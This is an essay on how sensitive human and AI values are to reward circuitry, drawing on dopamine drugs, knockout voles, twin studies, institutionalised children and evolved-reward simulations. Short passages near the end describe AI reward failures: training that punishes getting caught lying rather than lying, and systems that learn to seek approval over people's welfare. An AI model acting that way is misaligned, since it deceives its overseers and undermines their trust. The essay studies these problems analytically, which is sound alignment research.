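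Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, interviewed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada about compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and about binge eating. Of the patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would produce about one extra case for every ten patients who took them. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so part of the difference could have another cause, but patients often improve when they reduce the dose.

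One plausible explanation is that the drugs interfere with learning from losses. Dopamine normally dips when an outcome is worse than expected, but an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors and may partly hide the dip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gambler wins 45 per cent of his bets, and that a win strengthens the habit by 1 unit while a loss weakens it by k units:

average change per bet = 0.45 − 0.55k

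Without the drug, k is 1 and the average change is −0.10, so the habit fades. If the drug makes losses a fifth less effective, k is 0.8 and the average change becomes +0.01, so the habit slowly grows. A moderate change in the learning signal reverses the direction of learning here because wins and losses were nearly balanced.

Something similar may explain why more than four in five patients on the drugs had none of these problems. The drug can't strengthen a gambling habit in someone who never gambles. Weintraub and colleagues found that the problems were more common in younger patients, those with a family history of gambling problems, and those living in the United States rather than Canada. So the same drug can have very different effects depending on the person and their surroundings.

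It is less clear that the drugs change people's values. A patient may hate his gambling, hide it from his wife and feel enormous relief when it stops. His considered view of gambling may be unchanged, even though a powerful urge now overrides it. He also formed his values decades earlier with an ordinary dopamine system, so his case can't show what a child would come to care about if the drug's effects were present from birth. The disease itself also damages the dopamine system, and dopamine affects movement, attention and learning as well as reward.

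The case suggests that changing the rewards of a finished AI system is risky, because values formed under one set of reward signals may stop controlling behaviour when those signals change.

### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Animal experiments avoid many of these problems, because researchers can disable one component and compare the altered animals with normal ones. The best example involves prairie voles, small North American rodents that form lasting bonds with their mates. A bonded vole huddles with its partner and often attacks strangers of the opposite sex.

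For decades, researchers thought that this bond required oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. As *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* recounts, infusing oxytocin into the brains of female voles made them prefer a particular male, and a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor, the protein that lets a cell respond to the hormone, prevented this. Prairie voles have many more of these receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward, than vole species that don't form such bonds.

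Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to create three lines of voles with a broken oxytocin receptor gene. They confirmed that the animals' brains had no working receptors. Each vole then lived for a week with a normal partner of the opposite sex before choosing between that partner and a stranger.

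Voles in all three lines preferred their partners about as strongly as normal voles did. Two of the lines had roughly 20 to 27 animals of each sex in this test, and the third had eight. Most also attacked strangers more than partners, although males in the smallest group showed no clear difference. Mothers and fathers spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did. But the mothers raised fewer pups, and the pups were lighter, probably because the mothers released less milk.

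The bond formed without the oxytocin receptor, which had apparently evolved a central role in pair bonding. This seems to be evidence for low sensitivity, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers tested for a preference after a full week, and later experiments revealed differences that this test had missed.

In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) tested the animals sooner after pairing. Normal females preferred their partners after six hours together and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor did not. They did show the preference when females had a full day with their partners and males had seven days. Even then, females without the receptor were friendlier than normal females to a strange male when their partner was away.

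In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (September 2026), Long, Hoglen and colleagues reported a more troubling result in males. After five days, all ten normal males clearly preferred their partners. Of the nine males without the oxytocin receptor, five preferred their partners, three strongly preferred the stranger, and one had no strong preference. If the receptor made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all four males without a clear preference for their partners would lack it.

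The preferences of males without the receptor also seemed to depend more on how their first meeting with the female went. Those that spent more of the first half-hour sniffing her tended to prefer her five days later, while those that quickly settled down beside her tended to prefer the stranger. Long and colleagues found that brain activity during the first meeting also predicted the later preference in these males, but not in normal ones. They suggest that the receptor reduces this variation and guides males towards a common outcome.

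Biologists would call this canalisation if selection favoured the receptor partly for that effect. A developer who trained one AI system without such a stabiliser might get a good result and wrongly conclude that it was unnecessary.

These findings need larger studies. The predictions from the voles' first meeting used data from at most seven males without the receptor, and Long and colleagues urge caution. Their results for females also conflict with those of Sharma and colleagues. In the newer experiment, females without the receptor did prefer their partners after six hours, and they avoided strange males, whereas females in the earlier experiment had been unusually friendly to strange males. The two teams overlap and used the same line of voles, so the disagreement probably comes from small samples or details of the tests.

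Friendships depend on the receptor more than mating bonds do. Robert Sanders, writing for the University of California, describes experiments by Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues. Normal voles prefer a familiar companion after about a day together, but voles without the receptor took up to a week. When the researchers put established pairs into a large enclosure with other voles, the normal voles stayed near their companions at first, while those without the receptor mingled as if they had arrived alone. Females without the receptor pressed a lever more often to reach a mate than to reach a stranger, but they didn't press more often for a friend than for a stranger.

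Beery concluded that oxytocin affects which companions the voles choose more than how social they are. Voles without the oxytocin receptor still sought company and were less hostile to strangers. Someone who measured only general friendliness might think the change was harmless or even an improvement, and miss the loss of loyalty to particular companions.

It is also unclear why blocking the oxytocin receptor with a drug prevents bonding, while removing it from birth only delays bonding or makes it less reliable. The drugs may also affect other receptors, or a brain that develops without the oxytocin receptor may form bonds in some other way. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* quotes the neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson's warning that researchers don't know how far the brain compensates when a gene is missing from every cell from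 birth.

The voles don't compensate by producing extra oxytocin, and their nucleus accumbens releases less of it than normal. But the oxytocin they do release could act through the receptors for vasopressin, a very similar hormone. Researchers could test for compensation by removing the oxytocin receptor in adults, or by breeding voles that lack both kinds of receptor.

### Why some changes matter more than others

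Like blindness, the change to the voles was large but had surprisingly little effect on their mating bonds. Early prefrontal damage had severe effects although it left most of the brain intact, and ordinary medical doses of dopamine drugs can transform a patient's behaviour. Psychopathy and the friendliness of dogs are harder to classify, because we can see how much behaviour differs but don't know how large the underlying change is.

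An obvious difference between these cases is whether something else can replace what is missing. A blind child can learn to love her father through his voice and touch, and a vole may be able to bond through vasopressin or by spending longer with its partner. Anderson's patients apparently had no substitute for the damaged part of the cortex. This part may be needed to connect many rewards with what a person is thinking, so losing it would affect all of those rewards at once.

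The timing of a change also matters, but not always in the same direction. Prefrontal damage harms moral judgement more if it happens in infancy than in adulthood, presumably because adults have already learned right from wrong. Lacking the oxytocin receptor seems to harm a vole less if it never had the receptor than if it lost it later, perhaps because its brain has time to adapt. Removing a reward from a trained AI system is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if developers trained a new system without it, and vice versa.

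Pope also has to rule out the possibility that evolution gave voles backup mechanisms for bonding. Bonding is so important to a prairie vole's reproduction that selection may well have favoured more than one way to achieve it. If so, the voles' ability to bond without the receptor shows how well evolution protected this particular behaviour, and is weak evidence about a learning process that nobody has designed to be robust.

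Such results can transfer poorly between species. A female mouse without the oxytocin receptor releases no milk, and all her pups die within about a day, while many pups of vole mothers without the receptor survive. Berendzen and colleagues suggest that the two species may have evolved different ways of controlling nursing and parental care. But they also note that the mice came from inbred laboratory strains, while their voles were genetically varied. Inbreeding may have removed mechanisms that could compensate for the missing receptor. If so, losing the receptor can do little harm or kill a mother's whole litter, depending on her other genes, even within one species.

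## Twins, upbringing and culture

People with no rare gene or injury also differ in what they care about. One sister might spend her Saturdays volunteering at an animal shelter while the other works at the office. Psychologists have long studied how much genes and upbringing each contribute to this ordinary variation. Pope's argument instead concerns the fact that nearly everyone comes to care about friends and family. These shared values might come from inborn reward circuitry, or from lessons that every society teaches its children.

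### How twin studies work

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home with the same parents. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, as they were in callousness, genes are the likely reason. *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015) explains that researchers use this comparison to divide the differences between people into three parts. The genetic part is called heritability. The family part comes from surroundings that make twins alike, such as their parents' income or religion. The individual part covers everything else that makes them different, including separate friends, illness, luck and errors in measurement.

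A correlation of 1 would mean that twins always match, and a correlation of 0 that they are no more alike than strangers. If the effects of genes simply add up, then:

identical twins' correlation = genes + family

fraternal twins' correlation = ½ genes + family

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The children rated how much they resembled various imaginary people, such as someone who likes to plan his or her own activities. For self-direction, the wish to think and choose for oneself, the correlation was 0.37 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins of the same sex. This gives:

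genes = 2 × (0.37 − 0.19) = 0.36

family = 0.37 − 0.36 = 0.01

individual = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The estimate is imprecise because the sample had only 138 identical pairs and 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, so the true genetic part could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.8. Replacing the correlation for same-sex fraternal pairs with the 0.26 found for boy-girl pairs would lower the genetic part to 0.22 and raise the family part to 0.15. Kandler and colleagues therefore fitted a single model to all the twins and their parents, and estimated the genetic part at 0.39.

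The method also assumes that fraternal twins' surroundings are as similar to each other as identical twins' are. If people treat identical twins more alike because they look alike, the calculation wrongly counts some of the effect of that treatment as genetic.

### Genes, families and everything else

Across the eight values that Kandler and colleagues measured, genes accounted on average for 26 per cent of the differences between children, the surroundings that twins shared for about 8 per cent, and individual influences for 65 per cent. Some of the individual share comes from inconsistent answers. Correcting for this raises the genetic share to roughly a third and lowers the individual share to half. Parents passed on almost none of their priorities except through their genes.

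Parents may still influence their children. The method detects a family effect only if it makes twins more alike. If a strict father makes one twin obedient and the other rebellious, the method counts his influence as an individual effect.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins had more similar values than fraternal twins, and the shared family environment generally had weaker effects than genes. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, so it makes little sense to quote a single figure.

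Estimates of genetic influence on the same broad value can differ with age or with the test used. Uzefovsky and colleagues asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to sort cartoons, such as one of a child helping others, by how important each activity was to them. Genes accounted for 29 per cent of the differences in concern for other people's welfare and 47 per cent in the wish for power and achievement. Genes had no detectable effect on openness to change, which includes self-direction, whereas the German study found a substantial one.

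In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2022) used two samples of twins, totalling 2,020 people, and estimated that genes accounted for 49 per cent of the differences in how much people care about harm and fairness, and 66 per cent for loyalty, authority and purity. But according to *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, the first direct test of whether these moral concerns are heritable had found little evidence of genetic influence. In a study of Australian twins, reported in PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, genes accounted for 58 per cent of the differences in impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

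Twin studies may exaggerate the role of genes. Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA, by checking whether people with more similar genetic variants have more similar traits. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives the example of behavioural problems, for which twin studies put heritability at 58 per cent and DNA studies at 6 per cent. DNA studies can miss rare variants, so the lower figure may be too low, but a gap this large is a good reason to treat any single percentage with caution.

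Identical twins often disagree about what matters most. The German twins' correlations ranged from 0.19 for security to 0.50 for benevolence (caring for the people around one), even though each pair had the same genes and grew up in the same home. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) describes the influences that separate such children as "real but random". If small accidents of experience and development can reorder a person's priorities, then human values are quite sensitive when measured in detail, and two AI systems trained with the same recipe might also differ in their priorities.

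### What we can't learn from heritability

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a particular population that is due to genetic differences, so it can't show whether a trait that everyone has is learned. Nearly everybody is born with two legs, and most people who have only one lost the other through accident or illness. The heritability of the number of legs is therefore close to zero, even though genes cause people to grow two legs.

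The same goes for values. Suppose a person's concern for friends is the sum of an inborn part, which is 80 for everyone, and a taught part, which varies between 5 and 15. Its heritability is zero, although most of the concern is inborn. If instead the taught part is 80 for everyone and the inborn part varies between 5 and 15, heritability is 100 per cent, although most of the concern is taught.

We can't tell from twin studies whether the shared core of human values comes from reward circuitry or from culture. The small effect of families doesn't rule out culture, because two families in Cologne tell their children similar stories and send them to similar schools. Comparing these families doesn't show the effect of what they have in common.

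Heritability also doesn't measure sensitivity. Let s be the sensitivity of some value to a genetic setting, such as the strength of the reward for company, and let σ be how widely that setting varies in the population. If the response is roughly a straight line and nothing else genetic matters:

heritability = (s × σ)² / total variance in the value

The top of the fraction is 1 if s is 10 and σ is 0.1, and also if s and σ are both 1. With the same total variance, both populations have the same heritability, although values in the first are ten times as sensitive. Twin studies show that values respond to some genetic differences, but to find out how strongly, we would need to measure the settings themselves.

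### Geoffrey Miller's objection to shard theory

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory is close to a blank-slate theory, in which people are born with a few simple rewards and experience shapes everything else. He objected mainly to its assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random and learn from scratch. On his reading, the theory implies that genes have most of their effect before birth, so their influence should fade as people gain experience.

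Miller cited a great deal of evidence against this. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Brain scans show genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex. Some heritable preferences, such as what people want in a partner, appear only at puberty or later.

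Steven Byrnes, who also believes the cortex learns from scratch, replied that he found twin studies convincing and saw no conflict between them and his view. People with different inborn rewards will come to want different things even if every cortex starts out random in its details. Byrnes thinks genes fix the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which biases each region towards certain kinds of pattern, and that the reward circuitry changes with age. For example, no gene could be specifically for his liking of the Charles River, but genes may have shaped the sense of beauty that draws him to it.

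This would also explain why heritability can rise with age. Byrnes imagined a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards make her receptive to authoritarian ideas. If nobody around her holds such ideas, she won't be an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, and is likely to come across authoritarian arguments that appeal to her. An identical twin would tend to find the same arguments appealing, so their politics would become more alike.

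Religious values fit this pattern. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29 per cent in adolescence to 41 per cent in young adulthood. Authoritarian attitudes fit it poorly. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a 2025 study of twins and their families, found that people differed more in these attitudes as adults than as adolescents. The environment that twins share had become more important, and larger genetic differences didn't explain the increase. Parents also passed on authoritarian attitudes partly through the environment, but they didn't pass on a preference for hierarchy between groups this way.

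Turner had made a similar point about genes in an earlier discussion. Mathematical skill is heritable, but our ancestors had no use for algebra, so we are unlikely to have evolved a circuit for it. Turner suggested that genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. He expected something similar to explain why biases are heritable.

Miller also attacked Turner's claim that genes can't locate a learned concept in the brain. He argued that by the same logic, genes couldn't build a heart or a spine, since genes have no access to the finished organ. This misses Turner's point, which was about concepts that don't exist until a particular person has learned them. A heart grows in much the same place in everyone, so genes can build its connections without any learning.

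Byrnes and Turner give a plausible account of how shard theory and heritable values could both be right, but their account makes the inborn settings more important. If genes shape values through reward strengths and learning rates, how far could AI developers get those settings wrong and still produce a system that shares human values? GeneSmith, a commenter on Miller's essay, raised this question. The differences between twins come only from the narrow range of settings found in people.

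### Children who grew up in institutions

Twin studies also cover a narrow range of upbringings. Nine in ten of the German twins' families were middle or upper middle class. A family effect of a few per cent in such a sample is weak evidence of what would happen to a child without a family.

The best evidence on this comes from Romania. Around 2000, many abandoned children there lived in state institutions, where staff worked in shifts and each looked after a large group. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah set up the Bucharest Early Intervention Project to test whether foster care would help. They recruited 136 institutionalised children, aged about six months to two and a half years, and randomly assigned half to foster families whom the project trained and supported. The others continued in ordinary care, although many also left the institutions over the following years.

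When the children were three and a half, the researchers tested how securely they were attached to their caregivers. A securely attached child seeks comfort from the caregiver when distressed and soon calms down. About half of the foster group were securely attached, compared with fewer than one in five of those in ordinary care and about two thirds of local children who had always lived with their families.

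In 2015 Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported that, at about age 12, the children who had lived in institutions showed more callous-unemotional traits, on average, than those who never had. Boys in the foster group showed fewer of these traits than boys in ordinary care, but the researchers found no such benefit for girls. The boys' benefit seemed to depend on how well caregivers responded to a child's distress, rather than on whether the child was securely attached.

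Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of children whose parents treated them differently. The two groups should have had similar genes, so a difference between them probably came from their care. But the callousness result is based on only a few dozen boys, and an effect that appears in only one sex may be partly due to chance. Severe early neglect can also change how the brain grows, so the institutions may have altered the children's learning process and reward circuitry as well as their experience.

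Despite these doubts, the trial shows how much the environment can matter when it falls outside the range that twin studies usually cover. A child in an institution may be born with an ordinary drive for company, but if nobody reliably comes when she cries, she has few of the experiences that drive would normally help her learn from. A developer who copied the human reward circuitry perfectly could face a similar problem if the AI's training contained nothing like a responsive caregiver.

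### What different societies value

Comparing societies lets us see which values persist across much larger differences in upbringing. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition, achievement and power, and arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to go together next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, people who care a lot about others' welfare tend to care less about status. Kandler and colleagues note that researchers have found much the same arrangement in many countries and age groups.

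People in different countries also tend to agree roughly on what matters most, with benevolence usually near the top and power near the bottom. The German seven- to eleven-year-olds already showed this pattern, rating benevolence and pleasure at about 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, and power at only 2.4. When Ronald Fischer and Schwartz compared dozens of countries in 2011, they found that people's priorities differed far more within countries than between them. These findings come from questionnaires, however, and people may rate kindness highly because they know they should.

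In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues looked for moral rules in written accounts of 60 societies around the world. They theorise that morality is a set of solutions to the problems of cooperation that arise wherever people live together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. The researchers found 962 passages in which people clearly judged one of these behaviours to be good or bad, and in 961 of them people judged it good. The exception was in Chuuk in Micronesia, where people sometimes admired a man who stole openly, because it showed he feared no one.

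Few societies' records mentioned all seven, and the people who wrote them may have noticed familiar virtues more readily than unfamiliar ones. The researchers also looked only at whether people approved of each behaviour, which is a coarse measure because people may agree that one should help relatives and be brave but disagree about a man who avoids a battle to look after his children. Health & Medicine Week (2024) reports a twin study in which several separate heritable mechanisms seemed to influence these seven kinds of moral value.

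Economic games reveal more variation. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a stranger a share of some money. Both keep their shares if the stranger accepts, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. A purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero, so another selfish player would offer as little as possible. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game in 15 small-scale societies, mostly in the late 1990s. Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average and hardly ever refused a low offer. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and share out each catch, offered 58 per cent. In two groups in New Guinea, people often refused even offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

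Offers were generally higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where work required more cooperation outside the family. No society behaved as though everyone was purely selfish. So some concern with fairness appeared across very different cultures, but what people considered fair varied a lot.

If Curry is right, the rules people share need not be inborn, because people could also arrive at similar rules by facing similar problems. Hunters who can't kill a whale alone, for example, will soon learn that they do better by sharing. An AI system that never depended on anyone of roughly equal power would not have that reason to learn the rule.

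### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that culture supplies most of the content of human values. On his view, a child learns what "generous" means much as she learns what "chair" means, by predicting what the people around her will say and do. Adults often talk about right and wrong, so these concepts become prominent in her picture of the world, and praise and scolding then attach rewards to them. Inborn drives take over when she is hungry or in pain, but give her little guidance when she is safe and well fed. She then relies on learned ideas of what someone like her should do.

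Millidge thinks this explains why people can change their values after a conversation or a book, and why their opinions on unrelated political issues cluster. If the girl keeps hearing people praise two policies together, the two concepts move closer in her mind. Her approval of one then spreads to the other, even if no argument connects them.

This theory requires that something learned can become an end in itself, rather than remain a means to food or approval. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, rats repeatedly saw a signal just before they received sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, although it predicted a drink they no longer wanted. They had apparently come to value the signal for its own sake.

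Rigoli also suggests that people can adopt a goal just by watching others pursue it. Greer and Singer-Dudek tested something like this in 2008 with children aged three to five. At first, the children performed no better when they got a plastic disc for each correct answer. After they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the best evidence so far that people come to find things rewarding by imitation, but there are only a few such studies. Nobody has yet shown that an abstract idea such as generosity can become rewarding simply by being paired with other rewards.

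If Millidge is right, AI developers might not need to reproduce the human reward circuitry, because language models learn from an enormous record of the same stories, arguments and gossip that teach children what people value. Developers might even be able to teach an AI the ideals people profess without the appetites that stop people living up to those ideals.

But a system can understand a value without acting on it. Millidge thinks that learning the concepts is the easiest part of the problem and that language models have already largely done it. He is much less sure that reinforcement learning reliably makes a system pursue those concepts, or that its values would withstand strong pressure, including pressure from its own search for highly rated actions. Callous children illustrate the risk, since they hear the same stories as their classmates and usually know what other people consider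 wrong, but this knowledge affects them less.

### Why people take in their culture

Byrnes explains this difference by arguing that people absorb their culture largely because inborn social drives make them want to. A boy copies the slang and opinions of teenagers he admires, and may avoid those of a teacher he dislikes. He learns about both by observation, but adopts only what his drives make attractive. Without such drives, he might learn his society's rules in detail but follow them only when it suited him.

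The children may likewise have wanted the plastic discs because they wanted to be like the others. Rigoli discusses the theory that people imitate one another to satisfy inborn social needs, such as the need to belong, but objects that children also imitate when they have no obvious social reward to gain. In Albert Bandura's experiments in the 1960s, for example, children who had watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it themselves when that adult was absent. But a drive to resemble people one admires could still operate after those people have left, just as someone can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching.

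Culture may supply most of the content of human values, while the reward circuitry determines whether a person adopts them. Evidence that values vary between societies, or that people learn them through language, would then be no evidence that inborn drives are unimportant. The drive to be like others would multiply the effect of culture, just as the drive for company multiplies what the senses contribute. If the drive is about equally strong in everyone, all the visible differences would come from culture, even though culture would have no effect without the drive.

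Language models complicate Byrnes's argument, as he recognises. A child who hears a kind remark has to want to be kind before she will imitate it. Training a language model on the same remark makes it more likely to produce similar remarks, even without a social drive. The model also learns to produce the cruel remarks in its training text, so developers still have to select which of the many characters in the text it will resemble. Byrnes's objection is most serious for AI systems that learn mainly from reward and treat human culture as information about the world, because reading about human values would not by itself make those systems adopt them.

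## Whether AI developers must repeat evolution's search

If people absorb their culture because inborn drives make them want to, developers who train an AI mainly on reward will need a substitute for those drives. Signer thought Pope had overlooked where people's drives came from. Signer's argument, the search objection, is that human learning leads to kindness only because evolution had already found suitable reward circuitry. Developers would have to find an equivalent by trying out rewards, seeing what the resulting systems care about, and trying again. Signer wrote in 2022 that this process "looks much more like evolution".

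### What evolution had already done

Parents who want a kind child can influence only E, the environment. The child already has a working learning process (L) and working reward circuitry (R), because evolution built what Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, calls "a teacher inside the same brain". A developer has to supply L and R as well. Because people all have nearly the same drives, we can't learn from them how hard it is to find a suitable set of drives.

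Reward functions that lead to kindness can be easy to find even if they are rare, provided that developers can detect partial success. If a share p of all the reward functions a developer might write would lead to kindness, finding one by random trial would take about 1/p attempts on average. For a reward function with ten components, each acceptable in only a tenth of its range, p is one in 10 billion. But a developer who could check each component separately would need about ten attempts for each, or 100 in all.

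Natural selection had feedback of this kind, since a mother who cared slightly more for her infants probably raised slightly more of them. But it was extremely wasteful, because most of what each individual learned was lost when it died. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that evolution put billions of times more optimisation into the learning within each lifetime than into the genome. Developers can keep what they learn from a failed attempt, so the age of our species is a poor guide to how long their search would take.

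The search objection is easy to confuse with the argument about birth control, in which evolution is a designer that failed. The search objection is instead based on evolution's success, at least by our standards, in finding drives that make people care about one another. Pope's reasons for setting evolution aside mostly answer the argument about birth control, and they may even support Signer's view. In his first comment under Soares's essay, Pope wrote that evolution "optimized over our learning process and reward circuitry", which is the work Signer thinks developers would have to redo.

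### Asking people instead

Pope replied that developers don't have to search for reward circuitry, because they can get the reward from human judgements. They can train a reward model on those judgements, train the AI on them directly, or fine-tune a language model that has already learned a lot about people.

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers, A and B, and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula turns the scores into a prediction:

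P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. If A scores 2 points more, it predicts 88 per cent. Developers adjust the model until its predictions match the judgements they have collected, using each wrong prediction to work out which way to change the scores. They then use the model to score new answers while they train the AI. Learning from these errors is much faster than selection, in which the only feedback is that one creature left more offspring than another.

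Pope's reply answers part of the objection. Developers who have human judgements can use the results of evolution's search without repeating it, just as someone who has a key can copy it without trying every possible shape. But they are copying people's verdicts on particular cases, not the circuitry that helped produce them. Byrnes gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). Punishing an AI for lying is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, because nobody can punish a lie they haven't noticed, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one.

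Byrnes thinks human drives avoid this problem because they can respond to thoughts. A boy who returns a lost wallet when nobody is looking may imagine his friends' admiration and feel a small reward at once. A person who rates an AI's answers usually sees only the answers. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, adds that people disagree with one another and sometimes with what they said the day before.

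The reply also weakens the low-sensitivity argument. Pope's evidence is that children acquire robust values from crude rewards and a lot of experience. Children don't have a model of adult opinion scoring everything they say. The more developers rely on such a model, the less their training resembles human learning, and the less they can infer about the result from the fact that people born blind turn out kind. Their method could still work better than copying childhood, but they would need separate evidence that it is robust.

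A reader of Byrnes's essay argued that a language model learns many possible ways of behaving from its training text, and that fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning then selects among them. If one in a thousand of the characters the model can imitate is reliably kind, picking out that character should be far easier than building kindness from nothing. But the reader also warned that this process selects behaviour, which only weakly implies any particular goals.

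### Simulations in which rewards evolve

Computer scientists have imitated evolution's search on a small scale. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman described simulated creatures that looked for food and avoided predators on a grid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The first stayed fixed for life and scored how good the creature's situation was. The second chose the creature's actions and learned to repeat those that raised the score. The rewards evolved instead of being written by a programmer, because creatures whose inherited scoring taught them useful habits lived longer and had more offspring.

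Populations that could both learn and evolve did better than those that could do only one. When Ackley and Littman let one successful population run for much longer, its creatures evolved to approach food from birth. Because they no longer needed to learn this, selection stopped removing faulty inherited judgements about food, and those judgements got worse. Selection can therefore preserve good behaviour while the values underneath it get worse, at least until the creatures have to learn something new.

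In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto searched for the reward functions that best serve a given measure of fitness. In one experiment, a simulated agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its fitness was the amount of time it spent not hungry, so thirst affected its fitness only indirectly. The researchers trained agents with many different reward functions and compared the agents' fitness.

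The best rewards took account of thirst as well as hunger. Agents with these rewards did much better than agents with the obvious reward, fitness itself, which they received whenever they were not hungry. An agent with only the obvious reward gets nothing for a drink until it has crossed the grid and eaten, so it is slow to discover that drinking is useful. If relief from thirst is itself rewarding, the agent discovers this at once. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) also highlights this result, that a reward can differ from fitness and still serve it better.

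An agent that could plan perfectly would not need the extra reward. It helps these agents only because they learn slowly, so the best R depends on L. This is a further problem for copying human drives into a machine, because even a complete list of those drives would describe rewards that suit a human brain and childhood, and a different learner might need different ones.

The environment had a similar effect in another experiment, where boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best rewards made opening boxes enjoyable from the start, so that the agents already had the habit when food appeared. A designer who looked only at the first half of the agents' lives would have thought this reward pointless.

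Searches of this kind are expensive. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that they need two loops: agents learn for a lifetime in the inner loop, and selection changes their rewards in the outer one. The cost is roughly:

total cost = generations × agents per generation × cost of one lifetime

If training one large AI system costs $100 million, a search through 1,000 generations of 100 systems each would cost $10 trillion. Developers would have to search with small systems and hope that the rewards still worked in large ones, which is risky if the best reward depends on the learner. Singh and colleagues tried nearly every reward in the range they considered. Later researchers saved time by evolving the programs that compute rewards, according to the 2023 survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*.

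None of these searches selected for kindness. The experiments in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate* evolved rewards for players of the video game Pong, and as the title suggests, the same game can favour rewards for winning, losing or cooperating. A search finds rewards that score well on whatever measure the researchers select on. Evolution's measure happened to favour some kindness, but developers would have to choose their own measure.

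### Rewards that experts and language models write

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes argued that developers would not build human-level AI by imitating evolution. The builders of the first aeroplanes learned from birds and aerodynamics, without evolving flying machines over many generations. Byrnes thinks automated search is best for algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to design, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run.

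This argument is mainly about L. Byrnes expected developers to design the learning process themselves, largely ignore the rest of the brain, and add their own reward function, "starting with whatever is easy and obvious", then improve it by trial and error. So although he rejects the evolutionary analogy, his expectations about R are similar to Signer's.

Developers of game-playing systems have worked in much this way. Mathewson describes how OpenAI trained a team of AI players for the video game Dota. Experts on the game chose which signals to reward, gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights a few times. When the developers rewarded only winning and punished only losing, training was about ten times slower. Sony's researchers first rewarded their system for a racing game for progress around the track. It learned to follow a fast opponent safely instead of overtaking, so they added a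 reward for passing other cars.

Trial and error of this kind can produce a reward function that suits one learning algorithm and its settings but works badly with others. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, showed this in computer experiments and then saw it happen when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to rate each situation by how good it seemed, although a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

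The world of food and water shows how this goes wrong. Suppose an expert gives the agent 1 point for each moment when it isn't hungry, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both. An agent that travels between food and water might spend 10 of every 100 moments not hungry, 50 hungry but not thirsty, and 40 both, which earns it 35 points. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns nearly 50 in the same time. These rewards therefore train the agent to starve, even though the expert ranked the situations correctly.

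An expert who watches the starving agent will soon notice the mistake, because its world is simple and hunger is easy to measure. It would be much harder to notice that a system had learned to care about people's approval instead of their welfare.

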